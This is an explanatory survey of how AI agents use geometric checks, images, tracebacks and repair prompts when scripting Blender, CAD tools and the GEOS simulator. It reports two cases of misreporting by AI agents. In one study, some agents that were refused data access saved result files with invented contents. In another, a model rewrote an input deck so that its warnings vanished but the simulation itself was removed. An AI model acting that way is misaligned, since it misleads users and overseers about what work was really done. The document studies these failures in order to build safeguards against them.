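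### Where a bounding box misleads

Two objects can't touch if their bounding boxes don't overlap, but overlapping boxes don't prove that the objects touch. Suppose a chair is tucked under a table. The box around the whole table runs from −0.60 to 0.60 in x, −0.40 to 0.40 in y and 0 to 0.75 in z. The chair's box runs from −0.22 to 0.22, −0.70 to −0.20 and 0 to 0.90. The boxes share a block 0.44 wide, 0.20 deep and 0.75 high, but nothing touches, because the chair's seat is at 0.45, the underside of the tabletop is at 0.71 and the table's legs are well to either side. An agent that treated the overlap as a collision would pull the chair out by 0.20 and spoil the arrangement.

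One remedy is to give the tabletop and legs separate boxes. Another is a *mesh collision check*, which compares the surfaces themselves. To save time, the check often sorts each surface into a hierarchy of ever smaller boxes, called a bounding volume hierarchy (BVH), and compares individual triangles only where the small boxes overlap. However, the corrected lamp touches the table at z = 0.75, and the check may count this contact as a collision, depending on its settings.

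A box also fits an object less closely when the object is rotated. A lamp with a square base 0.20 wide needs a box about 0.28 wide when it stands at 45 degrees, and the corners of that box are empty. *PhyScensis* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that arranges objects on tables and shelves, therefore compares convex hulls, the outlines a rubber band would make around each object seen from above. This fits more objects onto a crowded table and is still much faster than comparing full surfaces.

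In CAD, a part's bounding box can be correct even when the part is wrong. Suppose a steel plate measuring 100 × 60 × 10 millimetres needs a hole 20 millimetres wide all the way through, but the agent's script drills only 6 millimetres deep. The bounding box is the same at either depth, because the hole lies inside it. The through hole would remove π × 10² × 10 ≈ 3,142 cubic millimetres and the shallow one removes π × 10² × 6 ≈ 1,885, so the faulty plate's volume is about 1,257 cubic millimetres too large.

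Volume would reveal this fault, but it isn't a complete description of the part either. A through hole about 15.5 millimetres wide removes almost exactly as much steel as the shallow one. Counting faces separates these two, because a hole that stops partway has a floor:

| | Through hole, 20 mm wide | Hole 6 mm deep, 20 mm wide | Through hole, 15.5 mm wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box (mm) | 100 × 60 × 10 | 100 × 60 × 10 | 100 × 60 × 10 |
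| Volume (mm³) | 56,858 | 58,115 | 58,113 |
| Faces | 7 | 8 | 7 |

*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines such measurements into short test programs. For a pedestal with three steps, one test checks that the solid fills less than 99% of its bounding box, because steps leave some of the box empty. Another requires exactly ten flat faces, which is correct if the steps are on one side. The description also allows steps on both sides, which would give fourteen faces, so this test can reject a valid pedestal even though the face count is exact.

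### Removing feedback from agents that build scenes

To test how much each kind of feedback contributes, researchers run an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SpatialGrammar* for an agent that furnishes rooms. The agent uses Claude Sonnet 4 to write a floor plan in a compact notation that places objects in grid cells. A compiler then turns the plan into 3D boxes and sets each object's height so that it rests on the surface below, which prevents the model from leaving objects such as lamps floating.

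A 3D engine then checks for collisions and reports, for example, that the sofa overlaps the coffee table in a certain cell. The agent also receives screenshots, from which it can judge things like whether the sofa faces the television. Tang and colleagues started with the model writing raw coordinates and added one part at a time:

| What the agent had | Requirements met | Objects in collisions |
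|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 62% | 66.7% |
| Grid notation | 83% | 13.6% |
| Grid notation and collision reports | 87% | 0% |
| Grid notation, collision reports and images | 90% | 0% |

The notation accounts for 21 of the 28 points gained, so making some errors impossible helped more than reporting them. Collision reports then removed the remaining collisions, and images added three more points. Tang and colleagues didn't test images without collision reports, so the last row shows only what images add when the agent already has exact information about overlaps.

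The collision figure should be read with the first column, because an empty room has no collisions. Holodeck, an older system in the same study, had no collisions in rooms with several objects but met only 55% of the requirements, apparently in part because it left out some of the furniture. The full SpatialGrammar agent met 83% in those rooms, but 3.4% of objects were in collisions, so its perfect collision score in the ablation doesn't hold for every kind of room.

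The PhyScensis experiment tested how detailed a report should be. A model writes relations such as "the notebook is in front of the laptop", and a separate program looks for positions that satisfy them. If it finds none, it reports which objects caused the failure and why, such as that they overlap or fall off the table. It also describes where there is still empty space. Wang and colleagues found that the model needed an average of 1.69 retries to get a valid arrangement when it was told only whether the program had succeeded, 1.43 when it was also given the reasons for failure, and 1.04 when it was given both the reasons and the empty regions.

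Adding images lowered the average number of retries only slightly, to 0.95, while the time per scene rose from 106 to 121 seconds, excluding rendering. The order of these results makes sense, because a message like "there is room behind the laptop" suggests a position to try, while "the cup doesn't fit" only rules one out. But the number of retries varied so much between scenes that its standard deviation was larger than its average in three of the four versions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Retries also measure only how quickly the agent reached a valid arrangement, not how good the arrangement was.

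Images have a bigger role in SceneAssistant, an agent that builds scenes of any kind in Blender from a written description. After each round of commands, it receives a picture, the coordinates of every object and a warning about any colliding surfaces. The picture labels each object with its name and shows a small set of axes in the corner, so that the model can match the picture to the names and directions in its commands. When Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Assistant*, removed the labels and axes, layouts became disorganised or lacked some objects. When they instead removed the collision warnings, objects passed through one another, although the model still received the picture. They present both results only as example images and do not report how often the faults occurred.

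The SceneAssistant paper compares the full system with a version that had no visual feedback. Ten people rated the layout of each of 22 scenes from 1 to 10, and the full system averaged 7.6 against 6.3 for that version. However, the version without feedback also had to write the whole scene as JSON instead of using SceneAssistant's commands. A third version wrote JSON but received feedback, and it scored 7.0, about 0.75 points more than the JSON version without feedback. That difference includes the effect of being able to revise as well as the effect of seeing images, because the version without feedback had only one attempt.

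In another Blender experiment, *VibePrevisBench* (2026) replaced every image returned to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a text placeholder on eight animation tasks with written instructions. The overall score fell by only 0.8 points on average. Scores on individual tasks changed by an average of 5.5 points, some up and some down, so eight tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

A second test suggests that this model gained so little from pictures because it was poor at extracting information from them. In five tasks, the agent had to recreate a scene from a video. When the developers replaced the video with an accurate text description, the agent's score rose by 15.6 points. The score of a model with better vision might have fallen further when the images were removed.

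### Why images help less with engineering parts

Mallis and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on 200 CAD designs. The models wrote scripts for CadQuery, a Python library for solid modelling, and a design counted as correct only if it passed every one of the benchmark's tests, about 15 on average. Each design had a detailed description with exact dimensions and an abstract one without them. The table gives the share of designs that passed:

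| Feedback to the model | GPT-5.2, detailed | GPT-5.2, abstract | Claude Sonnet 4.6, detailed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 60.0% | 50.5% | 64.0% |
| Error text | 48.0% | 69.5% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Error text and images from four sides | 48.5% | 69.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Results of tests that the model wrote itself | 50.0% | 72.0% | 59.0% | 76.5% |
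| Test results and printed measurements | 51.5% | 70.0% | 62.5% | 81.0% |

With detailed descriptions, 38 of GPT-5.2's 200 scripts crashed when it had no feedback, and none crashed when it received the error text. But the number of correct designs rose only from 86 to 96, because many scripts that ran still produced the wrong part. Adding images changed that number by one for detailed descriptions and had no effect on it for the other type of description. Mallis and colleagues tried images with only one model because the images used so many tokens.

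Test results and printed measurements helped more, especially with Claude. In one run, the tests showed that two pieces the model had tried to join were still separate solids, and the model moved them so that they overlapped. In a picture, two solids that barely meet can look like one. Claude's gain may be inflated, however, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the benchmark's tests, and the tests it wrote for itself may have resembled the ones used to score it. GPT-5.2, which had no such advantage, gained at most 3.5 points over error text alone.

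Gong and colleagues also found text more useful than images for CAD. Their agent received structured messages from FreeCAD and built 69.3% of the three-part designs correctly, while a variant that used images and a vision model built 50.3% correctly. For single parts, the gap was only 1.6 percentage points. In two of their examples, the vision model accepted a design that looked almost right, although one was missing a piece and the other had a wrong cut. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the variant also depended on the vision model's judgement, but it does show that bad visual feedback can be worse than none.

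These results differ from those for scenes partly because the faults differ. In a room or a landscape, the things that matter are mostly on the surface, and the request gives no number for many of them, such as the angle of a sofa. A part can fail because of a hole's depth, a wall's thickness or a join inside the solid. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EngiWorld*, a benchmark of professional engineering software, that a model can look correct and still be unusable because its surfaces don't form a valid solid. The request for a part also usually includes the numbers to check measurements against.

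The scoring methods also contribute to the difference. Neither is wrong, but each partly rewards the kind of feedback it resembles. People scored SceneAssistant by looking at pictures, which favours an agent that can look at pictures too, while programs scored the CAD designs by measuring their geometry, which favours an agent that can take measurements.

Images are still useful in CAD for finding large faults, though measurements are better for determining how large a fault is. The agent in *ArtisanCAD* (2026) combines eight views of a part into one picture, which a vision model checks for missing features and wrong proportions. If a bracket were missing an arm, its volume would also be wrong, but the volume wouldn't show which piece was missing.

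### When the only feedback is a comment on the picture

A picture can also show a fault clearly without indicating its cause. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) asked an agent to build a Blender scene from ready-made models, with a house in the middle, two or three trees and one or two cars. The agent started with no helper functions. After each run, a person looked at the rendered scene, without seeing the code, and commented on what was wrong. Functions that worked went into a library for the next cycle. A scene succeeded only if all the objects were present, stood on the ground, didn't collide and had plausible sizes.

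Three groups of runs differed in how detailed the instructions were. Group A had only general goals, group B also had numbers and size ranges, and group C had specific methods, such as using a BVH to check for collisions. Each group had two cycles of five runs. None of the 30 runs succeeded, because every one failed the collision requirement. The agent still wrote sound functions for clearing the scene, importing models and setting up lights, and it often met the other three requirements.

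Three consecutive runs in group C show how this happened. The instructions told the agent to check each new object for collisions with every mesh object in the scene. The ground is a mesh object, and a tree that stands on the ground touches it. The check therefore rejected every position, and the script ran out of time before it had placed any trees or cars, so the picture showed none.

The person commented that objects were missing, so the agent rewrote the code that imported and placed them. The trees and cars now appeared, but they overlapped the house because the new code left it out of the collision check. When the person pointed out the overlap, the agent put every mesh back into the check, including the ground, and the trees and cars disappeared again. Each comment was accurate and each change was a reasonable response, but the agent alternated between checking too many meshes and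 too few.

Wang and Wang explain that several causes can produce the same picture. Trees can be missing because the import failed, because they are outside the camera's view or because every position was rejected. The comment "the trees are missing" fits all three. Wang and Wang call the distance between the code, where the fault arises, and the picture, where the person sees it, the *observability gap*.

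To test this, they gave group D one extra fact about the code, that the collision check should exclude the ground. In all three tests, each starting with an empty library, the agent reached a successful scene within three cycles. The early failures were small errors of size or position. The agent could evidently write the code once it was told what was wrong.

That is strong evidence about this bug, but the extra fact given to group D was the solution itself, so the result doesn't show what feedback would have allowed the agent to find the cause. A log line such as "500 positions tried, 500 rejected, all touching Ground" might have been enough. Wang and Wang recommend reports of this kind but didn't test them. The groups also had unequal chances, since the first three stopped after two cycles and group D could take three.

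The experiment was small, with one type of scene, one person judging the pictures and one family of models, Claude. Even if the ten runs in a group had been independent, ten failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The runs weren't fully independent, because those in the same cycle shared a library. The agent also received a person's comments on the pictures, so the result doesn't directly measure how well a model examines the images itself. A model doing so would still face the same ambiguity, because a picture without trees looks the same whether the import failed or the collision check rejected every position.

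## Repairing a failed script

When a script fails, the agent can *repair* it. The model reads the original request, the failed script and whatever the host application reported, then writes a corrected version for the harness to run.

Three other responses resemble repair. A *blind retry* runs the same script again, so it helps only if something outside the script has changed. In a *fresh attempt*, the model discards the failed script and writes a new one from the original request. In *self-criticism without outside evidence*, the model rereads its script and revises it without any output from the host application.

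In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that this last method largely fails to correct a model's reasoning and can make its answers worse. The method is still of some use when the model checks its work against explicit requirements. For example, a model that rereads its script might notice that it made three table legs when the user asked for four. LLMR's Inspector, which read code before Unity ran it, prevented many crashes. But rereading can't show where Blender actually put an object, or whether the installed version has a command the model remembers from another version.

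### From a traceback to a corrected line

Suppose that a user of Blender 4.4 asks for a shiny glaze on a vase, and the agent writes this script:

```python
import bpy

mat = bpy.data.materials.new("Glaze")
mat.use_nodes = True
shader = mat.node_tree.nodes["Principled BSDF"]
shader.inputs["Roughness"].default_value = 0.2
shader.inputs["Specular"].default_value = 0.8
bpy.data.objects["Vase"].data.materials.append(mat)
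```

Blender stops at the seventh line and prints a traceback, slightly shortened here:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "glaze.py", line 7, in <module>
    shader.inputs["Specular"].default_value = 0.8
KeyError: 'bpy_prop_collection[key]: key "Specular" not found'
```

A `KeyError` means that the script looked something up under a name that doesn't exist. This one is the reverse of the error in the VETR example, where a script for Blender 3.6 used the newer name, and again the message doesn't give the right one. To find it, the agent can insert `print(shader.inputs.keys())` before line 7, which makes Blender list the shader's settings. The list includes both "Specular IOR Level" and "Specular Tint", so the model still has to choose. The first controls the strength of the reflection, and the corrected line is:

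```python
shader.inputs["Specular IOR Level"].default_value = 0.8
```

The script now runs to the end and glazes the vase. In a live session, the agent should also reuse the material the crashed script created, because rerunning the whole script would create a duplicate.

The agent could instead search the documentation, using the error text as the query. *LL3M* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Blender system that does this and gives the renamed "Specular" setting as an example. Its searchable database contains 1,729 pages of the official Blender 4.4 documentation. When a script crashes, a retrieval agent searches the database with the error message and summarises what it finds, and a coding agent then corrects the script. The two repeat this until the code runs. Because the database covers only version 4.4, the answer doesn't depend on which version of Blender the model learned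 most about.

On 17 objects, such as hats, animals and lamps, LL3M averaged 2.43 errors per object with the documentation and 3.29 without it. With the documentation, its scripts also used more kinds of advanced operation (5.86 on average, compared with 1.20), so simpler code doesn't explain the drop in errors. However, the retrieval agent looked up examples before the coding agent wrote anything, as well as searching with the error text later. The comparison removed both uses at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from searching with the error text. Wu and colleagues, whose agents were simply given the official documentation, found no consistent benefit.

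A smaller collection may be enough for errors that recur. CADSmith matches keywords in the traceback to a list of 25 common CadQuery failures and their solutions. The failures include a rounded edge with too large a radius and an outline that doesn't close. CADSmith also retrieves entries from a reference to 155 CadQuery methods. Some faults can be fixed without a language model. *CRAFT* (2026) describes an agent for OpenSCAD, a script-based CAD program. The agent first applies fixed corrections to common rendering problems, such as reducing an excessive level of detail, and then uses a vision model to look for errors of shape.

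### Keeping the repair small

The agent could also have stopped the crash by deleting line 7. The script would then have run, but the vase would have been duller than the user wanted. A repair has to remove the error and still do what the failed line was meant to do.

Prompts differ in how firmly they require this. The one in *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), a test of CAD scripts, includes the error message and asks for corrected code that follows CadQuery's rules. The stricter prompt in *CADForge* (2026) asks for the smallest technical repair that preserves the original geometry. If one operation fails, the model should replace only that operation. It may skip decorative rounding and return the main solid, but it must never replace a required cut with added material. The exception for decoration is sensible, but the model has to judge correctly what is decorative, because a rounded edge may be there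 to stop the part from cracking.

*TraceCAD* (2026) also limits the damage by trying several local repairs and ranking them by whether they run, export the expected files and leave the rest of the part unchanged. If none passes, it keeps the current program and tries again until its budget runs out, then returns a failure report.

Asking the model to diagnose an error before fixing it also helps. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) compared repair prompts on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with tests. One prompt asked only for a corrected function, and another asked the model to first work out what the error meant and what caused it. Over two rounds of repair, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose by 12.2 points with the diagnostic prompt and 6.7 with the fix-only prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 11.6 and 9.8 points, respectively. The exact gains are uncertain,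 because success rates varied by up to three points between runs even on the first attempt, before any repair prompt.

### Four kinds of error

Not every failure calls for a repair. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors by the right next step. Their categories apply to a host application as follows:

| Kind of error | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
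| Temporary | A texture download fails because the server is busy | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | Blender has no setting called "Specular" | Change the call |
| Unrecoverable | The agent has no permission to open the user's file | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | Blender quits with an error code and no traceback | Investigate |

Repeating a call is safe only if it can't make the same change twice. A timeout, for instance, doesn't prove that the operation failed.

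Some fixable errors are easier to repair than others. Across the seven models that Arimbur tested, repair succeeded for about 77% of undefined names, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed tests. The error message for an undefined name identifies the fault, whereas a failed test may show only that an answer was wrong. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025) reports a similar pattern with a module that rewrites error messages as short explanations. Removing the module lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's success by 9% and 12% on two benchmarks where a failed test prints little more than "AssertionError", but by only 4% on a third with more descriptive messages.

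The same error message can also belong to different categories. When CadQuery can't round an edge, it often reports only `BRep_API: command not done`, which contains neither the radius nor the largest radius that would fit. Suppose the user wants a plate 6 millimetres thick, with its top and bottom edges rounded to a 4-millimetre radius. The two roundings would need 8 millimetres of thickness. If the user doesn't mind a smaller radius, the error is fixable. If the thickness and radius are both fixed, no script can satisfy the request, and the agent should tell the user so. The agent has to measure the plate and reread the request to know which case applies.

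When the cause of a failure is unclear, the agent can write a script just to find it. *Fly-by-Code* (2026) tested this with agents that program a simulated flying robot to handle objects. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote a diagnostic program to view the scene from a more informative angle or touch something to test a suspected cause, and then revised the original program. With this method, it succeeded on 75% of attempts across six tasks, compared with 48.3% when it received a trace of the execution and 31.7% when it received only the final outcome. The test used a simulated robot rather than a Blender scene, but the method would suit failures like the missing trees in Wang and Wang's experiment.

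### The same error in a different place

Even when the right response is clear, a model may not choose it. Woo and colleagues found that the choice depends partly on where the error appears in the conversation. A model reads the conversation as labelled messages, which hold the user's requests, its own replies and the results of its tool calls. Harnesses normally put an error in the result of the call that failed. In two studies with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, Woo and colleagues moved the error to other positions and recorded what the model did next.

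The first study used 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools. When a temporary error appeared in its usual place, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. When the researchers deleted the failed call and restated the error in a user message, as a note from the software that runs the tools, those five models almost always took the right step after temporary and fixable errors.

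But Llama 3.1 8B now kept calling tools after unrecoverable errors too. Adding the instruction "Do not call any tool again" didn't make it stop in any of 60 cases, while a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59. The second study found the same problem in Llama 3.3 70B. With the usual placement, that model stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors. It stopped after only 2% when the failed call was removed, and after 100% when the call was kept and a new message followed it. Keeping the failed call and adding the note after it was therefore the safest arrangement overall, though not the best for every model.

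Woo and colleagues built this arrangement into the software that runs the models. The software detects an error, predicts its type and adds a note with a sentence of advice, such as that repeating the call should work. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points with models of 32 to 70 billion. These gains combine the effects of the new position and the advice. The software gave correct advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors and no advice for most of the rest. A version given the exact type of each error scored a further 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, which suggests that identifying the error matters at least as much as moving it.

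The change had no measurable effect on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, whose 24 tasks mix visible failures with silent data corruption. Loud/Quiet scores the final state after several turns, and Woo and colleagues suggest that one better decision after an error may not be enough to change that state.

The benefit was clearest in a small test with a coding agent that had to fetch data and save a result. When the data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new arrangement. Without it, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%. In the rest, they saved a result file with invented contents. Each model had only six tasks, so the percentages are rough, but an agent that can't stop may turn an unrecoverable error into a false result. None of these experiments included a leading commercial model, which might be less affected by the position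 of the message.

### Repair against fresh attempts

For a fixable error, the agent can repair the script or start again. If fresh attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, Pass@k is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Repairs need a different formula because each one builds on the last. Adnan and colleagues measure them with the *conditional repair rate*, Sᵢ/Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of tasks still unsolved before round i and Sᵢ is the number that round i solves. In Arimbur's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 120 of the 164 HumanEval exercises at the first attempt, which left 44 for repair:

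| Repair round | Still unsolved (Nᵢ) | Solved in this round (Sᵢ) | Sᵢ/Nᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 16 | 36% |
| 2 | 28 | 6 | 21% |
| 3 | 22 | 5 | 23% |
| 4 | 17 | 1 | 6% |

Dividing by the number of unsolved tasks matters because a late round has fewer tasks left to solve. The third round solved fewer exercises than the second, for example, but a slightly larger share of those that remained. If rᵢ stands for Sᵢ/Nᵢ, the chance that at least one of *k* repairs succeeds is

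1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₖ)

Suppose that a script has just failed and the agent can afford three more attempts. A fresh attempt always has a 0.4 chance of success. The first repair has a 0.5 chance, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. The agent's options include:

- Three fresh attempts: 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.78
- Three repairs: 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.67
- One repair, then two fresh attempts: 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.82

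The first repair is worth trying because it has a 0.5 chance of success, compared with 0.4 for a fresh attempt. A second repair is less likely to work than a fresh attempt. If the fresh attempt fails, the agent could repair that script too. If that repair also had a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that at least one of the three tries works would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.85.

These figures hold only if fresh attempts are independent, and they often aren't, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half the tasks have a 0.7 chance of success per attempt and half have a 0.1 chance. The average is still 0.4. But a task that has failed once is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is only 0.25. The chance that at least one of three more fresh attempts succeeds is then about 0.45, not 0.78, and three repairs at the rates above would be better.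 A fair comparison has to measure both methods on tasks that have already failed.

Fresh attempts can all fail for the same reason. A model that learned the name "Specular" from old scripts may use it in every new script, causing each one to crash, while a single traceback would expose the mistake. If the harness turns off the randomness in the model's output, a fresh attempt normally reproduces the failed script exactly.

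### What early experiments found

In Self-Debugging, a method from 2023, a model explained its code line by line and analysed the results of running it. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) reports that the method allowed up to ten attempts, but that successful repairs usually came within three.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with fresh attempts on Python exercises, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They allowed both methods the same total number of programs, counting new and repaired ones alike. The gains from repair were modest and sometimes absent. GPT-4 did best when it started with many different programs and repaired each one once. With ten initial programs and one repair each, its success rate was 1.05 times that of fresh attempts alone. With two initial programs and ten repairs each,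 it was 0.97 times. This fits the invented example, in which the best plan was to repair each new script only once.

Olausson and colleagues also found that diagnosis was the weak point. When people rather than GPT-4 explained the faults, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. The models are now old, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to current ones, but the experiment established the comparison that later researchers needed.

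Adnan and Kuhn measured how quickly repeated repair stops working. They fitted the curve E(t) = E₀e^(−λt) to the conditional repair rates of 18 models on HumanEval. E₀ is the initial effectiveness, t is the number of attempts and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts, which is about 0.9 attempts for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with a λ of 0.77. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

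They then used each model's curve to choose when to clear the conversation and start again, keeping the total at six attempts. All nine models tested improved with at least one of the two restart times. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, while models already above 90% gained between 0.6 and 3 points. Choosing the better restart time after seeing the results makes these gains look somewhat larger than they would be in practice.

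The decline may occur because a model gets stuck on a bad approach, or because the easy tasks are solved first, leaving harder ones for later rounds. Restarting helps, which supports the first explanation, but the curve alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Most of the models tested were small or old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable of them, solved every exercise within about two attempts, so there was no decline to fit.

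### Testing feedback against a placebo

A repair prompt changes several things at once. It gives the model another attempt, shows it the failed script and adds evidence about the fault. To separate these effects, İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a placebo, a prompt that looked like feedback but contained only general advice. Three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters attempted 290 tasks that they had failed eight times before. They had four more attempts under each condition:

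| What the model received with the task | Tasks solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Failed script and results of failed tests | 26 |
| Results of failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed script and general advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed script only | 8 |

Showing a model its failed script made it less likely to succeed. Adding the test results offset this harm (26 versus 11) but didn't make repair better than starting again. Even under the best conditions, the model solved only 9% of these very hard tasks, and in a smaller separate sample the placebo did better than real test results.

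Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar experiment on 378 ordinary Python tasks, including the easy ones. Each model could retry a failed task up to eight times:

| What the model received on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task (fresh attempts) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed script and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
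| Failed script and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model succeeded on only 56.6% of tasks with a single attempt, and most of its gain came from having more attempts. Without a fresh-attempt condition for comparison, test output would have appeared to help it a lot. Verma attributes the harm to *anchoring*, in which a model that sees its old script stays close to it. When models could see the old script, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

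Unlike İşcan, Verma found no measurable difference between real test output and an empty notice. This may be because İşcan's prompts contained up to six failed tests and the tasks were harder. Both studies found that fresh attempts are a strong alternative for small models. Anchoring also did less harm as the models' first attempts improved, and by 7 billion parameters the difference between repair and fresh attempts was too small to measure. This makes sense, since a script with one wrong name is a better starting point than one built on a wrong idea.

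### Tests on newer models

Arimbur compared repair, meaning five sequential attempts with error messages, with five fresh attempts on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts (79.9% against 76.8%). Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout did better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%, and 89.6% against 86.0%), and Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. But the fresh attempts used random sampling and the repairs didn't, so feedback wasn't the only difference between the two methods. Repair's leads were also only four to six exercises, and the comparison left out the Gemini models used in the rest of the experiment. The results are consistent with the trend in Verma's study, but they are weak evidence on their own.

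More recent coding agents sometimes need little feedback of any kind. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 63% of software bugs when it couldn't run any code and 64% when it could. It used 56% fewer tokens when it couldn't run code. These agents could find the faulty code by reading it. That is harder with a script that controls a program like Blender, because the result also depends on the installed version and the contents of the open document.

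The closest evidence on scripts that control a host application comes from a CAD experiment by Mallis and colleagues. Giving GPT-5.2 the error text stopped its crashes on detailed descriptions but corrected few of its designs. The experiment compared this with a model that received no feedback, so it doesn't show how many of those crashes a fresh attempt would have avoided.

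## Revising the plan when the document has already changed

Repairing a script leaves the plan unchanged, but the plan may be wrong. In a live session, the failed script may also have already changed the document. The agent then has to decide how much of its work to keep.

The agent can edit a line, rewrite the script or change the plan. A *line edit* changes one value or command and leaves the rest of the script alone. A *rewrite* replaces the script but follows the same plan. A *new plan* changes what the agent is trying to build, or the steps it takes to build it.

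Suppose a user asks for 30 books in a row on a shelf one metre wide, and some of the books end up beyond the end of the shelf. If the row starts at −1.0 but the shelf starts at −0.5, the agent should change only the row's starting position, because a rewrite might lose the colours and heights that were already right. If the model instead wrote out all 30 positions itself and got many of them wrong, moving one book would push it into the next, so the agent should write a new script that places each book against the measured edge of the one before.

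The books might also be 4 centimetres thick, which makes the row 1.2 metres long. No script can fit them on the shelf, so the agent has to use two shelves, leave out some books or ask the user. A line edit would make matters worse. If the agent reduced the spacing to 3.3 centimetres, the row would be 99.7 centimetres long and would pass a length check, but each book would overlap the next by 7 millimetres.

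### Deciding where the fault lies

The feedback could be identical in all three cases, so the agent needs a way to trace a fault to its source. *CADForge* describes a system that does this while rebuilding an object part by part from a single picture. Each part goes through two stages. In *geometry reasoning*, a vision model describes the part and its relation to earlier parts, and a short program calculates its main dimensions. In *code synthesis*, a model turns those dimensions into a CadQuery script.

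If the script crashes or produces an invalid solid, a code repairer receives the error message and revises only the code. If the script runs, the harness renders the object from two angles, with the new part in blue and the older ones in grey, and a review agent compares these pictures with the original. When the agent finds a fault, it decides which stage caused it and sends its comments there. For example, if a chair leg is too short because the calculated length was too short, the comments go to the geometry reasoning stage. If the length was right but the script used it as the leg's width, only the code has to change. The system allows five code repairs and three failed reviews per part.

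In a test on 170 objects, removing the review agent increased the average distance between the rebuilt surface and the correct one by 23%. Removing geometry reasoning increased it by 16%, and removing the initial division into parts increased it by 12%. Reviews matter partly because each new part takes its dimensions from earlier ones, so an uncaught mistake spreads to later parts. Because the test removed the whole review, it doesn't show how often the review agent traced errors to the right stage, or how much that helped.

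*From Idea to Co-Creation* (Gao and Juluri, 2026) divides the work in Blender among a Planner, an Actor and a Critic, all using GPT-4.1. The Planner keeps a to-do list, the Actor carries out its tasks, and the Critic inspects a screenshot and data about the scene. The Critic's comments go back to the Planner, which adds, changes or removes tasks. Every fault the Critic finds therefore leads to a change in the list, even if it could be fixed by editing one line of the script. A person can also step in, for instance to ask for a round table instead of a square one.

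Gao and Juluri tried this on a cake, a table and a car made of simple shapes. They report better proportions and materials than in the first round, which they treat as the work of a single agent. The later rounds also gave the agents more attempts, so the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The Actor sometimes did not act on the Critic's feedback, and after about three rounds the results often stopped improving or got worse, much as they do with repeated repair.

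### A rewrite that removed the simulation

A study from Stanford shows how a rewrite can clear an error message and ruin the result. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) built an agent that uses GEOS, a program that simulates fluids and rock underground, to model carbon dioxide storage. The agent writes an input file, or *deck*, rather than Python. The deck describes the rock, fluids, wells and calculation methods, and its *events* set what GEOS does and when. The format has about 275 kinds of element and nearly 3,000 attributes, and it changes between releases.

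During development, one deck produced warnings about its events. The model rewrote the whole deck, which removed the warnings but also removed the event that drove the solver, the part of GEOS that does the calculation. GEOS then exited without simulating any time steps. An agent that measured progress only by the number of warnings would have mistaken this for an improvement.

Taverniers and colleagues therefore limited what a repair may change. When a user-supplied deck fails, the harness first looks for a ready-made correction. If it has none, the model reads the request, the deck and the error messages, and proposes a local edit. The model must name the exact attribute or element to change. To insert something, it must name one existing element to put it in, and it may delete only a named element that nothing else in the deck refers to.

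An ordinary program applies the edit to a copy of the deck. It checks the structure and the physical values, and whether the required contents are still there. If a check fails, the current deck stays unchanged. The harness doesn't repeat an edit that left the same error in the same place, and it passes the problem to a person when it reaches its limit, normally 20 attempts.

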